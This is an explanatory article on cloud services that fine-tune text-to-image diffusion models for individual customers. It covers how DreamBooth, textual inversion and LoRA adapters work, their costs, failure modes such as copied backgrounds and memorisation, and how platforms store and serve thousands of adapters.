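# Fine-tuning image models on demand in the cloud: how the services work, how open models shape the market, and what risks adapted models carry

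## Pretrained image models and what per-customer fine-tuning means

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. What it draws depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its makers set by training it on a very large collection of captioned pictures. This general-purpose version is called a base model. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a small set of new examples so that it can draw something new, such as one particular dog or one illustrator's style. Since 2022, cloud companies have sold fine-tuning as a self-service product. A customer uploads a few pictures and gets a private version of a model that someone else built.

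Suppose a shoe company is about to launch a running shoe and wants two hundred catalogue pictures of it in different settings. A base model can draw running shoes in general but not this one, because no photograph of it existed when the model was trained. The company has fifteen photographs of the shoe from its own studio, and fine-tuning is one way to use them.

### From prompt to picture

These services mostly adapt diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. A typical recent example is FLUX.2 klein, a small model whose weights anyone may download. *ImageTTS* (2026), a paper on repurposing FLUX.2 klein to produce speech, describes the model's three parts: a text encoder, an autoencoder that converts pictures to and from a compact form, and a transformer (the type of neural network also used in chatbots) with 3.9 billion weights, which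 generates the picture.

The text encoder runs first, converting a prompt such as "a running shoe on wet pavement at dusk" into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. In FLUX.2 klein, the text encoder is an ordinary language model, Qwen3, which stays frozen while the image part trains.

The model then draws the image in a compressed space to save computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted that most of the data in a digital image describes detail too fine for anyone to notice. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on the pixels, so they spent computation on this detail too, and training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time. Rombach and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder once, with an encoder that shrinks a picture and a decoder that restores it, and ran the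 diffusion model only on the shrunken version. *Latent Fusion* (2026), a paper on photo editing with FLUX.2 klein, gives the sizes for this current model. The encoder makes the picture eight times smaller in each direction, and the model then combines each two-by-two block into one unit, called a token. A photograph of 2048 by 1360 pixels, about 2.8 million pixels, becomes 10,880 tokens. The saving in computation is greater than the reduction in tokens, because the transformer compares every token with every other, and that part of the work grows with the square of the number of tokens.

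Noise removal is the step that needs the training. Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026), in *Asuka-FM*, set out the version now common. The training program takes a compressed picture and some random noise, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the picture, which is the direction leading from one to the other. The program squares the error in that prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce it, then repeats this with other pictures and other values of t, millions of times over. (Rombach's group had their network predict the noise itself, a close relative of the same idea.)

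Running the trained model to produce an image, known as inference, works in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise, where t is 1. The network predicts the direction, the program moves a short distance back along it, and the two repeat this until t reaches 0. Because there was no picture under the starting noise, the steps produce a new one that fits the prompt, and different starting noise gives a different picture. The number of steps varies. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes two versions of the company's October 2026 open model. In speed tests, the base version used 50 steps, and the "distilled" version, which had extra training to shorten the process, used 16. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished tokens back into pixels in a single pass.

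### Why the base is expensive and the adaptation is cheap

A base model has to learn what everything looks like, how light falls on it, and which words go with it. *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of what it cost to train a model with 6 billion weights. Training took 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors, equivalent to nearly 36 years on a single one, and cost $628,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Almost half of that went to the first stage, which used images of 256 by 256 pixels. The total covers only processor time, not salaries or data collection. The team described it as low and said that leading models often need orders of magnitude more.

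A recent exception is Asuka-FM, a small model that Rodrigo González and colleagues trained on one gaming graphics card for $53.20. It has about 206 million weights, and its main training stopped at 512 by 512 pixels. On GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position, it scored 0.609. The much larger FLUX.1 scored 0.66, and the open model i1, which cost about $380,000 to train, scored 0.84. These scores are closer than the difference in cost would suggest. But Asuka-FM uses an existing autoencoder and text encoder, and some of its training pictures were synthetic, so the $53.20 leaves out costs that others paid. A company that needs sharp catalogue photographs would still start from a larger model.

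Adapting a model skips nearly all of this work. The base model can already depict pavement, dusk and shoes in general, so the fifteen studio photographs only have to teach it one particular shoe. Much of the model can stay unchanged. In Hugging Face's guide *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware*, the text encoders and the autoencoder stay frozen and only the transformer is trained. Even in the transformer, the usual method leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter (LoRA), a small file of added weights that changes the model's output. According to Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026), training such a file takes roughly one to three hours on a consumer graphics card. The cloud company Replicate at one time quoted about $1.85 for a typical run on an earlier FLUX model, using around 20 pictures and 20 minutes of processor time.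 Z-Image's training bill would cover some 340,000 such runs, though this is only a rough comparison because the two figures concern different models.

### How the services began

Outsiders need a model's weights to adapt it themselves, even when doing so takes little computing. In early 2022 the best-known image models, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on their owners' servers. On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model built on the compressed-space design from Rombach's group. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* offered the weights for download under a licence that allowed commercial use, and put the memory needed to run them at 6.9 gigabytes, within reach of a good home computer. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that, unlike with DALL-E, "they released the whole thing". Two methods for teaching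 such a model a new subject from three to five pictures, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, appeared the same month. Paid services followed within weeks. In *This is how I made these freaky AI selfies*, Tirosh describes trying one called Astria in October 2022. He uploaded photographs of himself, paid $3, waited about 90 minutes and could then generate as many portraits as he liked. Avatar AI and Profile Picture AI arrived soon after Astria, according to Product Hunt's *cartoonish avatars and twitter feuds*.

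The one the public noticed was Lensa, an older photo app from Prisma Labs that added "Magic Avatars" in November 2022. Users uploaded 10 to 20 selfies, and the app used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of them, at $3.99 for fifty, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Editing App Soars to Top of Apple Charts* (2022). Estimates of its earnings differ. In NPR's *A rocky past haunts the mysterious company* (2023), a company official estimated more than $70 million in November alone. That is hard to reconcile with the analytics figures PetaPixel cited in early December, which put all spending in the app since 2018 at almost $29 million. Ariel (2023), in *Is the Ride Over for Lensa AI (and AI-Generated Art)?*, estimated $37.5 million after the app stores' fees, and a total of about that size looks more believable. Either way, Lensa had shown within a month or two that people would pay for a model's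 output when it was based on their own pictures.

### What counts as fine-tuning on demand

Four marks separate fine-tuning on demand from the other ways to get custom pictures out of an image model:

- The customer supplies the examples.
- The platform, meaning the cloud company, supplies the computing.
- The job starts without a sales contract.
- The result serves that customer alone.

Replicate's *fast-flux-trainer* has all of them. The shoe company would upload a zip file of its photographs (10 to 20 are recommended) through a web form or from its own software. It would also choose a trigger word, a made-up string such as TOK that the training ties to the shoe. The service captions the pictures automatically, trains on eight Nvidia H200 processors and bills by the second. The finished adapter goes to a location the company has picked on the platform, where a prompt like "a photo of TOK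 on wet pavement" will generate an image of the shoe. The company can also download the file or have the service save it to an outside library. So "serves that customer alone" means that the job is run for one customer, who can still share the result later.

Renting a bare processor is hard to classify because it meets the definition if read literally. Rodrigo González and colleagues quote a rate of $0.33 an hour for a gaming card in a cloud data centre. The shoe company could rent one without talking to a salesperson, upload its photographs and keep the resulting model. But it would also have to choose a base model, install the training software and pick the settings, and the rental company need not know that any training is going on. Supplying the computing should therefore mean running the training job, which excludes bare rentals. Some offers fall in between. AWS's *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA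 fine-tuning and image generation* provides sample code that a customer can run as a job on a fleet of rented processors, with training taking 15 to 45 minutes. Amazon supplies the code as well as the machines, but the customer still sets up the job. That seems to fall just short of the definition, though a slightly more finished version would qualify.

A long prompt does not count as fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a company describes its shoe in three hundred words, down to the stitching, the model can only combine things it learned in training. The resulting shoe will match the text but probably have the wrong sole.

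Uploading a picture along with the prompt comes much closer to per-customer fine-tuning. Many current models accept such reference images, which guide one request and change no weights; Black Forest Labs allows up to ten with its October 2026 model. The customer supplies examples, the platform does the computing, and nobody signs a contract. But this produces no custom model, so the next request starts from the unchanged base and the customer has to send the pictures again. That may not matter much for a catalogue. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) recommends the company's newest model for entire product catalogues because of how faithfully it follows reference images.

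Downloading someone else's adapter also gives the user a custom model, but one trained on another person's examples. Public libraries hold many such adapters. One is mariosesan's *trained-flux2-klein-4b*, an adapter for FLUX.2 klein with the sample prompt "a photo of sks dog", which one line of code loads on top of the base model. Its users did not choose the training pictures, and any other visitor can use the same adapter. A customer can also train an adapter at home and upload it to Black Forest Labs, which then runs it on its own servers. Only the inference is on demand in that case, but the customer uses the adapter much as if the platform had trained it.

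A more expensive option is to hire the people who built the model. With FLUX 3.1, Black Forest Labs lets companies license the weights, fine-tune them on their own products or visual style with help from its engineers, and run the result on their own infrastructure. The training examples and the finished model both belong to the customer. This is a consulting project, because the customer has to negotiate a licence and provide the machines. A large shoe brand might prefer this arrangement, but a small one with fifteen photographs and a launch next week will use the web form.

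### Who is involved

If the small company does that, five parties have some part in the catalogue, and only two of them deal with each other directly.

The model maker trained the base model. It has no contact with the shoe company and may earn nothing from the job if it gave the weights away. The model library, a public site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, hosts base models and adapters for download, and the platform may have got its copy there. The platform runs the training and later the inference, and bills the customer. The customer is the shoe company, which picks the photographs and publishes the results. Both the platform and the shoe company are downstream users, since each adapts or deploys a model that another party trained.

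One firm can hold several of these roles. Black Forest Labs makes models, runs customers' adapters on its servers and sends out engineers. The shoe company would take on a new role if it posted its adapter in a library, because other people could then build on the adapter as the company built on the model maker's work.

The fifth party is the person depicted. Six of the fifteen photographs show a runner wearing the shoes, with her face visible. In 2022 Tirosh passed on a warning from Astria that the model can learn anything that stays the same from shot to shot, even the background, as part of the subject. The adapter may therefore be able to generate the runner as well as the shoe, in scenes she never posed for. With the selfie apps, the customer was usually the person depicted, but the runner has no account on the platform and may not know that the adapter exists.

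## How a few pictures change a large model

The fifteen photographs of the shoe go through the same kind of training that produced the base model. In the version from Rombach's group, where the network predicts the noise, training tries to make this quantity, the denoising loss, as small as possible:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the compressed picture with noise mixed in at level t, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the prediction of the network with weights θ. The double bars and the 2 mean adding up the squared errors, and E means averaging over many pictures, noise samples and noise levels. Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA can all use this loss, but textual inversion trains only the entry for a single word, DreamBooth trains every weight in the model, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

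### Textual inversion: one new word

A text encoder first looks up each word of the prompt in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) added an entry to this table for an invented word, S*, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The new entry starts as a copy of the one for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". Over 5,000 steps, training adjusts it until prompts like "A photo of S*" lead the model to reproduce the three to five example pictures. In the formula, this means finding the embedding that minimises L while θ stays fixed.

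Since no weights change, the model can still draw everything it could before, but S* can only call up what the existing weights can produce. Gal and colleagues noted that their results were variations on the subject and could differ from it. That may be fine for a picture of a favourite toy, but it is less useful for a picture of a shoe that buyers will compare with the one they receive.

### DreamBooth: retraining the whole model

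*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains all the layers of the model, again with three to five pictures. Every picture gets the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word that comes to stand for the dog in the pictures. The word "dog" lets the model reuse what it can already draw, including views of a dog that the pictures do not show.

The rare word is a short, uncommon entry from the text encoder's own vocabulary. An English word like "special" would be a poor choice because it already has a meaning, which training would first have to undo. A random string like "xxy5syt00" is not much better, because the encoder may split it into single letters that have strong associations of their own.

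Training on "a [V] dog" also changes what the model draws for plain "dog". If it goes on long enough, every dog starts to look like the customer's. To prevent this, DreamBooth first has the untouched base model generate up to about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and then trains on those as well:

L = E [ w ‖x̂(x_t, c) − x‖² + λ w′ ‖x̂(x′_t′, c′) − x′‖² ]

The first term covers the customer's picture x with its caption c, "a [V] dog". The second covers a generated picture x′ with the caption c′, "a dog". Here the network outputs the clean picture, x̂, instead of the noise. The noisy inputs are x_t and x′_t′, and the weights w and w′ depend on the noise level. λ sets how much the second term counts. Ruiz and colleagues set it to 1 and trained for about 1,000 steps, which took five minutes with Stable Diffusion on one Nvidia A100 processor.

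They tested the method on 30 subjects (21 objects and 9 pets), generating four images for each of 25 prompts per subject, or 3,000 images in all. To measure likeness, they used DINO, an image-recognition network that converts each picture into a list of numbers, then compared the lists for generated and real pictures and averaged the similarity. A second network, CLIP, scored how well each generated picture matched its prompt.

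| | Likeness to the subject (DINO) | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.774 | – |
| DreamBooth on Google's Imagen | 0.696 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.255 |

Real photographs of the same subject score 0.774 against each other because the pose and background vary, so 0.774 is about the highest score a method should get. A survey of 72 users also favored DreamBooth, which received 68% of the verdicts on likeness, while textual inversion received 22% and the rest were undecided. All of these scores are for models from 2022, and they are more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting what a platform delivers now.

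Two further tests measured the effects of the extra loss term and the ordinary word in the caption. Adding the loss term reduced the likeness between pictures of random members of the class and the customer's subject from 0.664 to 0.493, but it also slightly reduced likeness for the subject itself, from 0.712 to 0.684. The ordinary word mattered even more. On a set of five subjects, likeness was 0.744 with the correct word, 0.454 with a wrong word and 0.303 with none. When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical.

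### LoRA: a small added matrix

Retraining every layer leaves each customer with a complete copy of the model, which an adapter avoids. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already introduced adapters of this kind for language models. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. To each matrix it adapts, LoRA adds a correction:

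W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

- W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, which stays frozen.
- A is a new matrix with r rows and k columns.
- B is a new matrix with d rows and r columns.
- r, the rank, is a small number that the user picks, such as 16.
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts.
- W is the matrix that the adapted model actually uses.

For example, a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix holds 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together. Training therefore adjusts about 1% as many numbers as the full matrix holds.

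The saving comes at the cost of flexibility. A condenses the 3,072 incoming numbers to 16, and B spreads those 16 out to 3,072 again, so the correction can respond to only sixteen features of its input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs few such features, and on the language model GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Something similar seems to hold for pictures of a single subject. Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025), in *T-LoRA*, trained adapters for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger 2023 model, and got a likeness score of 0.890 at rank 4 and 0.901 at rank 64, with sixteen times as many trained numbers. (They measured likeness with CLIP, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

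B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the platform can permanently add the correction to W₀, which makes the model no slower than the original, or keep it in a separate file and load it when the customer needs it.

That file is small. The 5.6 billion weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, Black Forest Labs' open model from October 2026, take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting the text encoder. *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, Black Forest Labs' guide to the previous generation, puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes, so between 56 and 1,120 adapters would fit in the same space. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 correction for one 3,072 by 3,072 matrix takes about 0.2 megabytes. Xia (2026), in *MORE*, adapted 342 matrices in FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024. If all of them were that size, the rank-16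 file would be about 67 megabytes, which is within the guide's range.

LoRA and DreamBooth can be used together, because LoRA limits which numbers change and DreamBooth is mostly a recipe for captions and training pictures. Xia combined them by training one LoRA per subject, with captions such as "a sks cat" and "a sks vase". The trigger word in Replicate's service, TOK, serves the same purpose as DreamBooth's [V].

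### What the customer chooses

The photographs matter most. Black Forest Labs recommends at least 1,024 pixels, varied angles and lighting, a mix of close-ups and full scenes, and no repetitive backgrounds. Fifteen shots from a single studio session may fail to meet most of these recommendations. Variety helps even with very few pictures. When Soboleva and colleagues went from one training picture to three with different backgrounds, the prompt-match score rose from 0.232 to 0.251 and likeness stayed the same.

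The pictures then need captions. Black Forest Labs advises customers to describe everything visible except the thing they want to teach. This advice follows from how the loss works. If a caption mentions a grey studio floor, those words already account for that part of the picture, so training is less likely to attach the floor to TOK. If the caption leaves the floor out, TOK is the only word that can account for it. The same applies to the runner who appears in six of the photographs. Automatic captions save work, but the software cannot tell which details belong to the product, so it may describe the stripe that TOK should stand for.

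The number of steps and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) determine how much the adapter changes. For FLUX.2 klein, Black Forest Labs suggests learning rates of 0.00008 to 0.0001 for an adapter and lower ones for retraining the full model. It suggests 1,500 to 3,000 steps for a character and 1,500 to 2,500 for a style. In Civitai's *Flux 2 Klein LoRA training*, a typical run has 2,000 steps. If each step uses one picture, that run uses each of the fifteen photographs about 133 times.

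Rank is harder to choose because a higher rank lets the model learn more about the shoe but also more about the studio floor. In Soboleva's tests with a single training picture, the prompt-match score on SDXL fell steadily from 0.250 at rank 4 to 0.232 at rank 64. On FLUX.1-dev, ranks 4 and 16 scored about the same (0.263 and 0.264), and rank 64 scored clearly lower, at 0.247. Hugging Face says that users often set α equal to the rank or to a multiple of it. When α equals the rank, the factor α/r is 1 and has no effect.

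A customer with no strong opinions could leave most of these settings at the platform's defaults and put the effort into the photographs.

### Copied backgrounds and lost variety

The most common failure is an adapter that draws the shoe well but also reproduces the studio background. Ruiz and colleagues saw this in 2022, mostly when the prompt resembled the original setting. They also saw poses revert to those in the training pictures.

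Soboleva and colleagues looked for the cause by training SDXL adapters on only part of the noise range. Training on the noisiest fifth quickly produced copied poses and backgrounds. So little of the picture is visible at those levels that the network has to fill in the whole layout, and it takes that layout from the training pictures. Leaving those levels out caused other problems. An adapter trained only at medium noise kept a boot's metal fittings but made the boot too short, and one trained only at low noise lost both shape and detail.

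Stopping training early does not reliably keep unwanted details from the training pictures out of new ones. After 200 steps, one adapter was already adding a flower from its training photograph to new pictures, although it could not yet draw the cat it was being trained on properly.

The remedy from Soboleva and colleagues keeps all noise levels but uses a lower rank where there is more noise, starting from half the full rank. With a single training picture and a full rank of 64, it raised the prompt-match score from 0.232 to 0.256, higher than an ordinary adapter scored with three pictures. People noticed even this small difference, and preferred the new method for prompt match in 71% of comparisons. For likeness, they preferred the ordinary adapter in 61%, which Soboleva and colleagues attribute to its tendency to reproduce the original photograph. The better method therefore depends on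 the job, and a catalogue may well need the extra likeness.

In more extreme cases, an adapter produces near-exact copies of whole training pictures. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, deliberately caused this by including 50 pictures in the training set 50 times each. The resulting adapters scored 0.74 to 0.93 on a copy-detection measure where values around 0.5 suggest little copying. Removing the duplicates before training lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.73. They describe copying as relatively weak under ordinary training, but two of their three training sets held roughly 800 to 1,000 pictures. Copying could be worse in a job with fifteen photographs, each used more than a hundred times. Deleting near-identical frames from the studio session is easy and probably helps.

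Someone who has only the finished adapter cannot do that. For this case Yu and colleagues split each BA into simple components and weakened those that had little in common with the main directions of the base model's own matrix, where most of the copying turned out to sit. That lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.68 without access to any training picture. They also tried it on 20 FLUX adapters from Civitai that imitate well-known characters, celebrities or styles. Ten raters found it the best of five methods at suppressing the copied material in every case. This ranks the methods but does not show how often adapters in circulation copy their training pictures. (Copying is also a privacy problem when the pictures are private, which a later section covers.)

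### Changes to other words

An adapter can also change how the model draws things the customer didn't mean to change, especially other objects of the same class as the subject. If the shoe company asks for a crowd at the start of a marathon, every runner may be wearing the new shoe. DreamBooth's extra loss term reduces this effect, and a newer method, *MINDiff* (2025), adds a setting that weakens the subject's influence so that the picture follows the rest of the prompt more closely.

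It is less clear whether the damage reaches unrelated words. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) used DreamBooth to tune three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten different subjects. Each tuned model then drew 240 pictures for every class in a set of categories, such as 102 kinds of flower, and the pictures for each class were averaged into a typical example. If real photographs of a flower no longer matched its typical example, the model had presumably become worse at drawing that flower. Average matching accuracy on the flowers fell by less than 3 points for all three versions, but the results had a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points. The paper interprets this spread as severe damage to a few flowers, which the average hides. Because the results pool models tuned on different subjects, some of the spread may instead reflect differences between those models.

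They also built a tool that searches for the words a given fine-tuning job has changed most. When Stable Diffusion 3.5, the newest of the three models, was tuned on a dog, the tool returned "bible", "dragon" and "devil". The evidence that these words changed more than others is weak. Pictures for the most-changed words had a quality score of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the least-changed words, and the other measures were just as close. The tuning therefore seems to have affected pictures for all words about equally.

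This hardly matters for a catalogue, because every prompt is about the shoe. If the company needs a picture of something else, it can use the base model without the adapter, which it could not do with a fully retrained copy.

### Two adapters in one picture

Suppose the company also sells a jacket, trains a second adapter for it and wants both products in one photograph. Simply loading both adapters, so that each matrix becomes W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (leaving out the scaling factors), usually fails. Xia tried it in FLUX.1-dev with pairs of subjects from pools of 10 and 20 adapters, making 120 pictures for each pool. Both subjects survived in two pictures (1.7%) for the smaller pool and four (3.3%) for the larger. The base model, given only the ordinary names of the objects and no adapter, produced both in 26.7% and 23.3% of pictures. In the failures, one subject vanished, the two fused into a hybrid,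 or the picture split into a collage.

The sum applies both corrections to every part of the picture, so the patch that should become the jacket also receives the changes meant for the shoe. The adapters in Xia's test also shared the trigger word "sks", which Xia describes as typical of adapters in public libraries. Separate trigger words would remove that confusion, but both corrections would still apply to the whole picture. Even adapters whose captions have nothing in common change overlapping weights. *LILAC* (2026) reports that independently trained adapters for different people are not orthogonal, meaning that their corrections push partly in the same directions, and attributes unwanted mixing of identities and styles to this overlap. Its remedy is to activate only one adapter at a time.

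Xia's method merges the whole pool into one small adapter. During the first 30% of the noise-removal steps, it confines each subject's part to its own region of the picture, which fits with Soboleva's finding that the noisiest steps determine the layout. When someone specified which subject went on the left and which on the right, both subjects appeared in 94.2% of pictures with 10 adapters and 78.3% with 20. With automatic placement, the figures were 70.0% and 55.0%, against 50.8% and 35.8% for the best earlier method tested.

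The alternative is to train one adapter on both products from the start. *SeqLoRA* (2026) points out that such joint training needs all the pictures at once, which is impractical for a large library and raises privacy problems when the pictures belong to different users. Neither objection applies to a company that owns both sets of photographs. It could give the shoe and the jacket different trigger words and train on both together, but it would have to repeat the training to add a third product.

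### Why an adapter needs its own base model

An adapter is a list of corrections that make sense only for the weights that training started from. The simplest obstacle to using it with another model is size, since a correction with 3,072 rows cannot be added to a matrix with 4,096. On Civitai, an adapter trained on the 4-billion-weight or 9-billion-weight version of FLUX.2 klein works with that same version for inference.

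An adapter needs more than matching sizes to work on another model. During training, A learns to detect certain combinations of the numbers passing through the network, such as one that happens to track the outline of a sole. Another model trained from scratch will represent soles by a different combination. Adding the adapter to that model would produce no error message, but the picture would be distorted or have no shoe in it.

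Models that start from the weights of an existing one and change them only moderately are an exception, because the old combinations keep roughly their old meaning. *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely two models are related by breaking down each weight matrix into its main directions and comparing those of the two models. The score is 1 when both sets of directions span the same space and 0 when they have nothing in common. The method transfers an adapter only into layers where the score is high enough.

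To make this work, they trained an adapter that can only strengthen or weaken directions already present in the base model. They moved one for a visual style called BlueFire from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Realistic Vision 3.0, which they treat as another version of the same base. The transferred adapter scored 0.332 for image quality, compared with 0.331 for one trained directly on Realistic Vision. An ordinary LoRA moved between related models did not capture the style. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a way to convert ordinary adapters too, for example from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller version of SDXL that cannot use its adapters directly. Both methods rely on the two models being related, so neither is likely to work between unrelated designs.

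The shoe company should therefore keep its fifteen photographs and their captions. If the platform drops the base model next year, the company can train a new adapter on the replacement in an hour or less. Someone who downloaded an adapter from a library without its training pictures cannot do this.

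## How a platform trains and serves thousands of custom models

Training the shoe adapter takes minutes and happens once. Serving it is harder for the platform because the company may want two hundred pictures in the week before the launch and none in the month after, and thousands of other customers use their adapters just as irregularly.

### One job, from upload to finished picture

On Replicate, the shoe company can add its own captions to the zip file of photographs as text files with matching names, so that img_0.txt describes img_0.jpg. It also creates an empty model to hold the finished adapter. The company's software can start the job through the platform's API, the interface through which programs send requests. The software sends the address of the zip file, the name of the destination model, the trigger word and a setting for whether to learn a subject or a style. It gets back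 a record of the job and can check the status until training ends.

A platform could screen the photographs at this point, before it spends any computing on them. Replicate's instructions go straight from the upload to the captions, and the check that Replicate does describe comes after generation. On its website, a safety checker looks for nudity and violence in pictures made with SDXL or its fine-tuned versions. Customers who use the API can switch it off, for instance because they have a checker of their own. (A later section covers screening for misuse of real people's faces.)

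Once the pictures have captions, the training job needs a free machine with eight processors, where it runs for about 1,000 steps at the suggested setting. The platform stores the adapter at the destination, and if the company retrains it, the platform adds a new version and keeps the old one. The company's software can then send prompts containing TOK to the model's address. The platform marks each request as starting, processing, succeeded, failed or cancelled, and a successful request returns a link to the picture. The company has to save the picture within an hour, because Replicate then deletes the files from API requests. These pictures are generated on whatever hardware runs the base model, so this stage doesn't use the eight training processors.

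The cloud company fal offers a similar training job for Z-Image Turbo, a fast version of Alibaba's model. The customer uploads a zip file of images with optional captions, chooses whether training should focus on content, style or a balance of the two, and sets the number of steps, from 100 to 10,000. The service returns the adapter and a small settings file, and a separate endpoint runs the base model with an adapter. AWS's sample code also splits the work into two jobs. One trains the adapter and saves it to a file, and the other loads it with the base model and generates images across several machines.

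All three let the customer keep a copy of the adapter. The selfie apps of 2022, such as Lensa, gave users their portraits but no file that they could run elsewhere. If the shoe company had to leave its platform, it could run its adapter on any other platform with the same base model.

### Three ways to avoid idle processors

*SWIFTDIFFUSION* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an H800 processor took 2.9 seconds to generate one SDXL picture. At that speed, two hundred pictures take less than ten minutes. If the platform reserved a processor for the shoe company for a month, those pictures would keep it busy about 0.02% of the time.

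The platform could instead put several customers on each processor, but a complete model for every customer soon fills the memory. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up 11.2 gigabytes without its frozen text encoder, which customers can share. With adapters, they can share the rest of the model as well. The sums for 1,000 customers, using the adapter sizes from the previous section, are as follows:

| | Memory per customer | Memory for 1,000 customers |
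|---|---|---|
| A full model each | 11.2 GB | 11,200 GB |
| Shared base, small adapters | 10 MB | 21.2 GB |
| Shared base, rank-16 adapters | 67 MB | 78.2 GB |
| Shared base, large adapters | 200 MB | 211.2 GB |

A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold seven full models, so the platform would need 143 processors to keep all thousand models ready, with hardly any memory left for generating images. The shared base and a thousand rank-16 adapters would just about fit on one processor. The platform can also keep the adapters in the machine's ordinary memory or in remote storage, so that the processor holds only the base and the adapter in use, which together take up about 11.3 gigabytes.

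The advantage shrinks when adapters are large. *LEGODIFFUSION* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an 886-megabyte adapter for Stable Diffusion 3, almost a quarter of the size of the 3.9-gigabyte model. Swapping it in took 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.43 seconds to load a fresh copy of the model.

Alternatively, the platform can store each customer's model and start a machine only when a request arrives. The customer then waits through a cold start while the model loads into a processor's memory. Google Cloud contrasts this with an ordinary web service, which loads code but not gigabytes of weights when it starts. Replicate turns off models that nobody has used for a while and warns that restarting one can take several minutes. To avoid some restarts, it leaves a machine on for a few minutes after the last request. Customers can also pay to keep at least one machine running, but its processor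 is then idle between requests.

Fine-tuned models on Replicate used to take up to a few minutes to start. In September 2023, Replicate's *Fine-tuned models now boot in less than one second* announced that new ones would no longer have this delay. According to Replicate's *Billing*, these models start quickly because they run on a shared pool of machines that already have the base model loaded. The customer pays only while a request is running. Most other private models run on their own machines, and their customers also pay for start-up and idle time, so the shared pool is the better deal for a small company with an adapter.

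### Packaging a model with Cog

A customer's model that does not fit the shared pool may need particular versions of several software libraries and a particular type of processor, so code that ran on the developer's computer may fail on the platform's. The usual remedy is a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines.

Replicate's open-source tool Cog builds such containers. According to the research firm Sacra, each one holds the model's code, weights and supporting software, and uploading it creates a web address for requests. When a request arrives, the platform runs the container's predict() function. Replicate's earlier FLUX trainer is also a Cog project. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, it includes code for both training and generating images.

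The standard format matters because Replicate's catalogue is so large. It held more than 50,000 models and fine-tuned versions when Cloudflare, which runs a global computer network, announced that Replicate was joining the company (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare also planned to use Cog to let customers run their own models on its network.

A container makes a model portable but doesn't reduce its size, so if every customer's container included a complete model, the platform would have to transfer gigabytes at each cold start. With adapters, one container holding the base model can serve every customer, and the platform loads a comparatively small adapter file for each one.

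### How long one picture takes

Even with the base model already running, an adapter adds a delay. Li and colleagues break down the time for one picture like this:

T = T_load(C) + T_load(L) + T_patch(L) + T_enc + N × [T_comp(C) + T_comp(B)] + T_dec

B stands for the base model, L for LoRA adapters, and C for ControlNets, which are additional networks that make a picture follow a given outline or depth map.

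- **T_load(C) and T_load(L)** are the times for loading the ControlNets and the adapters into the processor's memory. Two adapters with a total of about 800 megabytes took more than a second to arrive from a remote store.
- **T_patch(L)** is the time for adding the adapters' corrections to the base weights. With Hugging Face's standard software, this took two seconds for one adapter of 341 megabytes.
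- **T_enc** is the time the text encoder needs for the prompt.
- **N** is the number of noise-removal steps, 50 in these tests. At each step the ControlNets run for T_comp(C) and the base model for T_comp(B).
- **T_dec** is the time the decoder needs to produce the pixels.

The shoe company uses no ControlNets, so both C terms are zero. Encoding, noise removal and decoding together make up the 2.9 seconds for a plain SDXL picture. If loading time grows in proportion to size, a 341-megabyte adapter adds about 0.4 seconds for loading and two for patching, which nearly doubles the wait to 5.3 seconds.

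Most of the two seconds is avoidable. The standard software replaces each affected layer with a new one that stores the correction separately, which is convenient for further training but unnecessary for generating images. SwiftDiffusion, built by Li and colleagues, adds the corrections directly to the existing weights and removes them afterwards.

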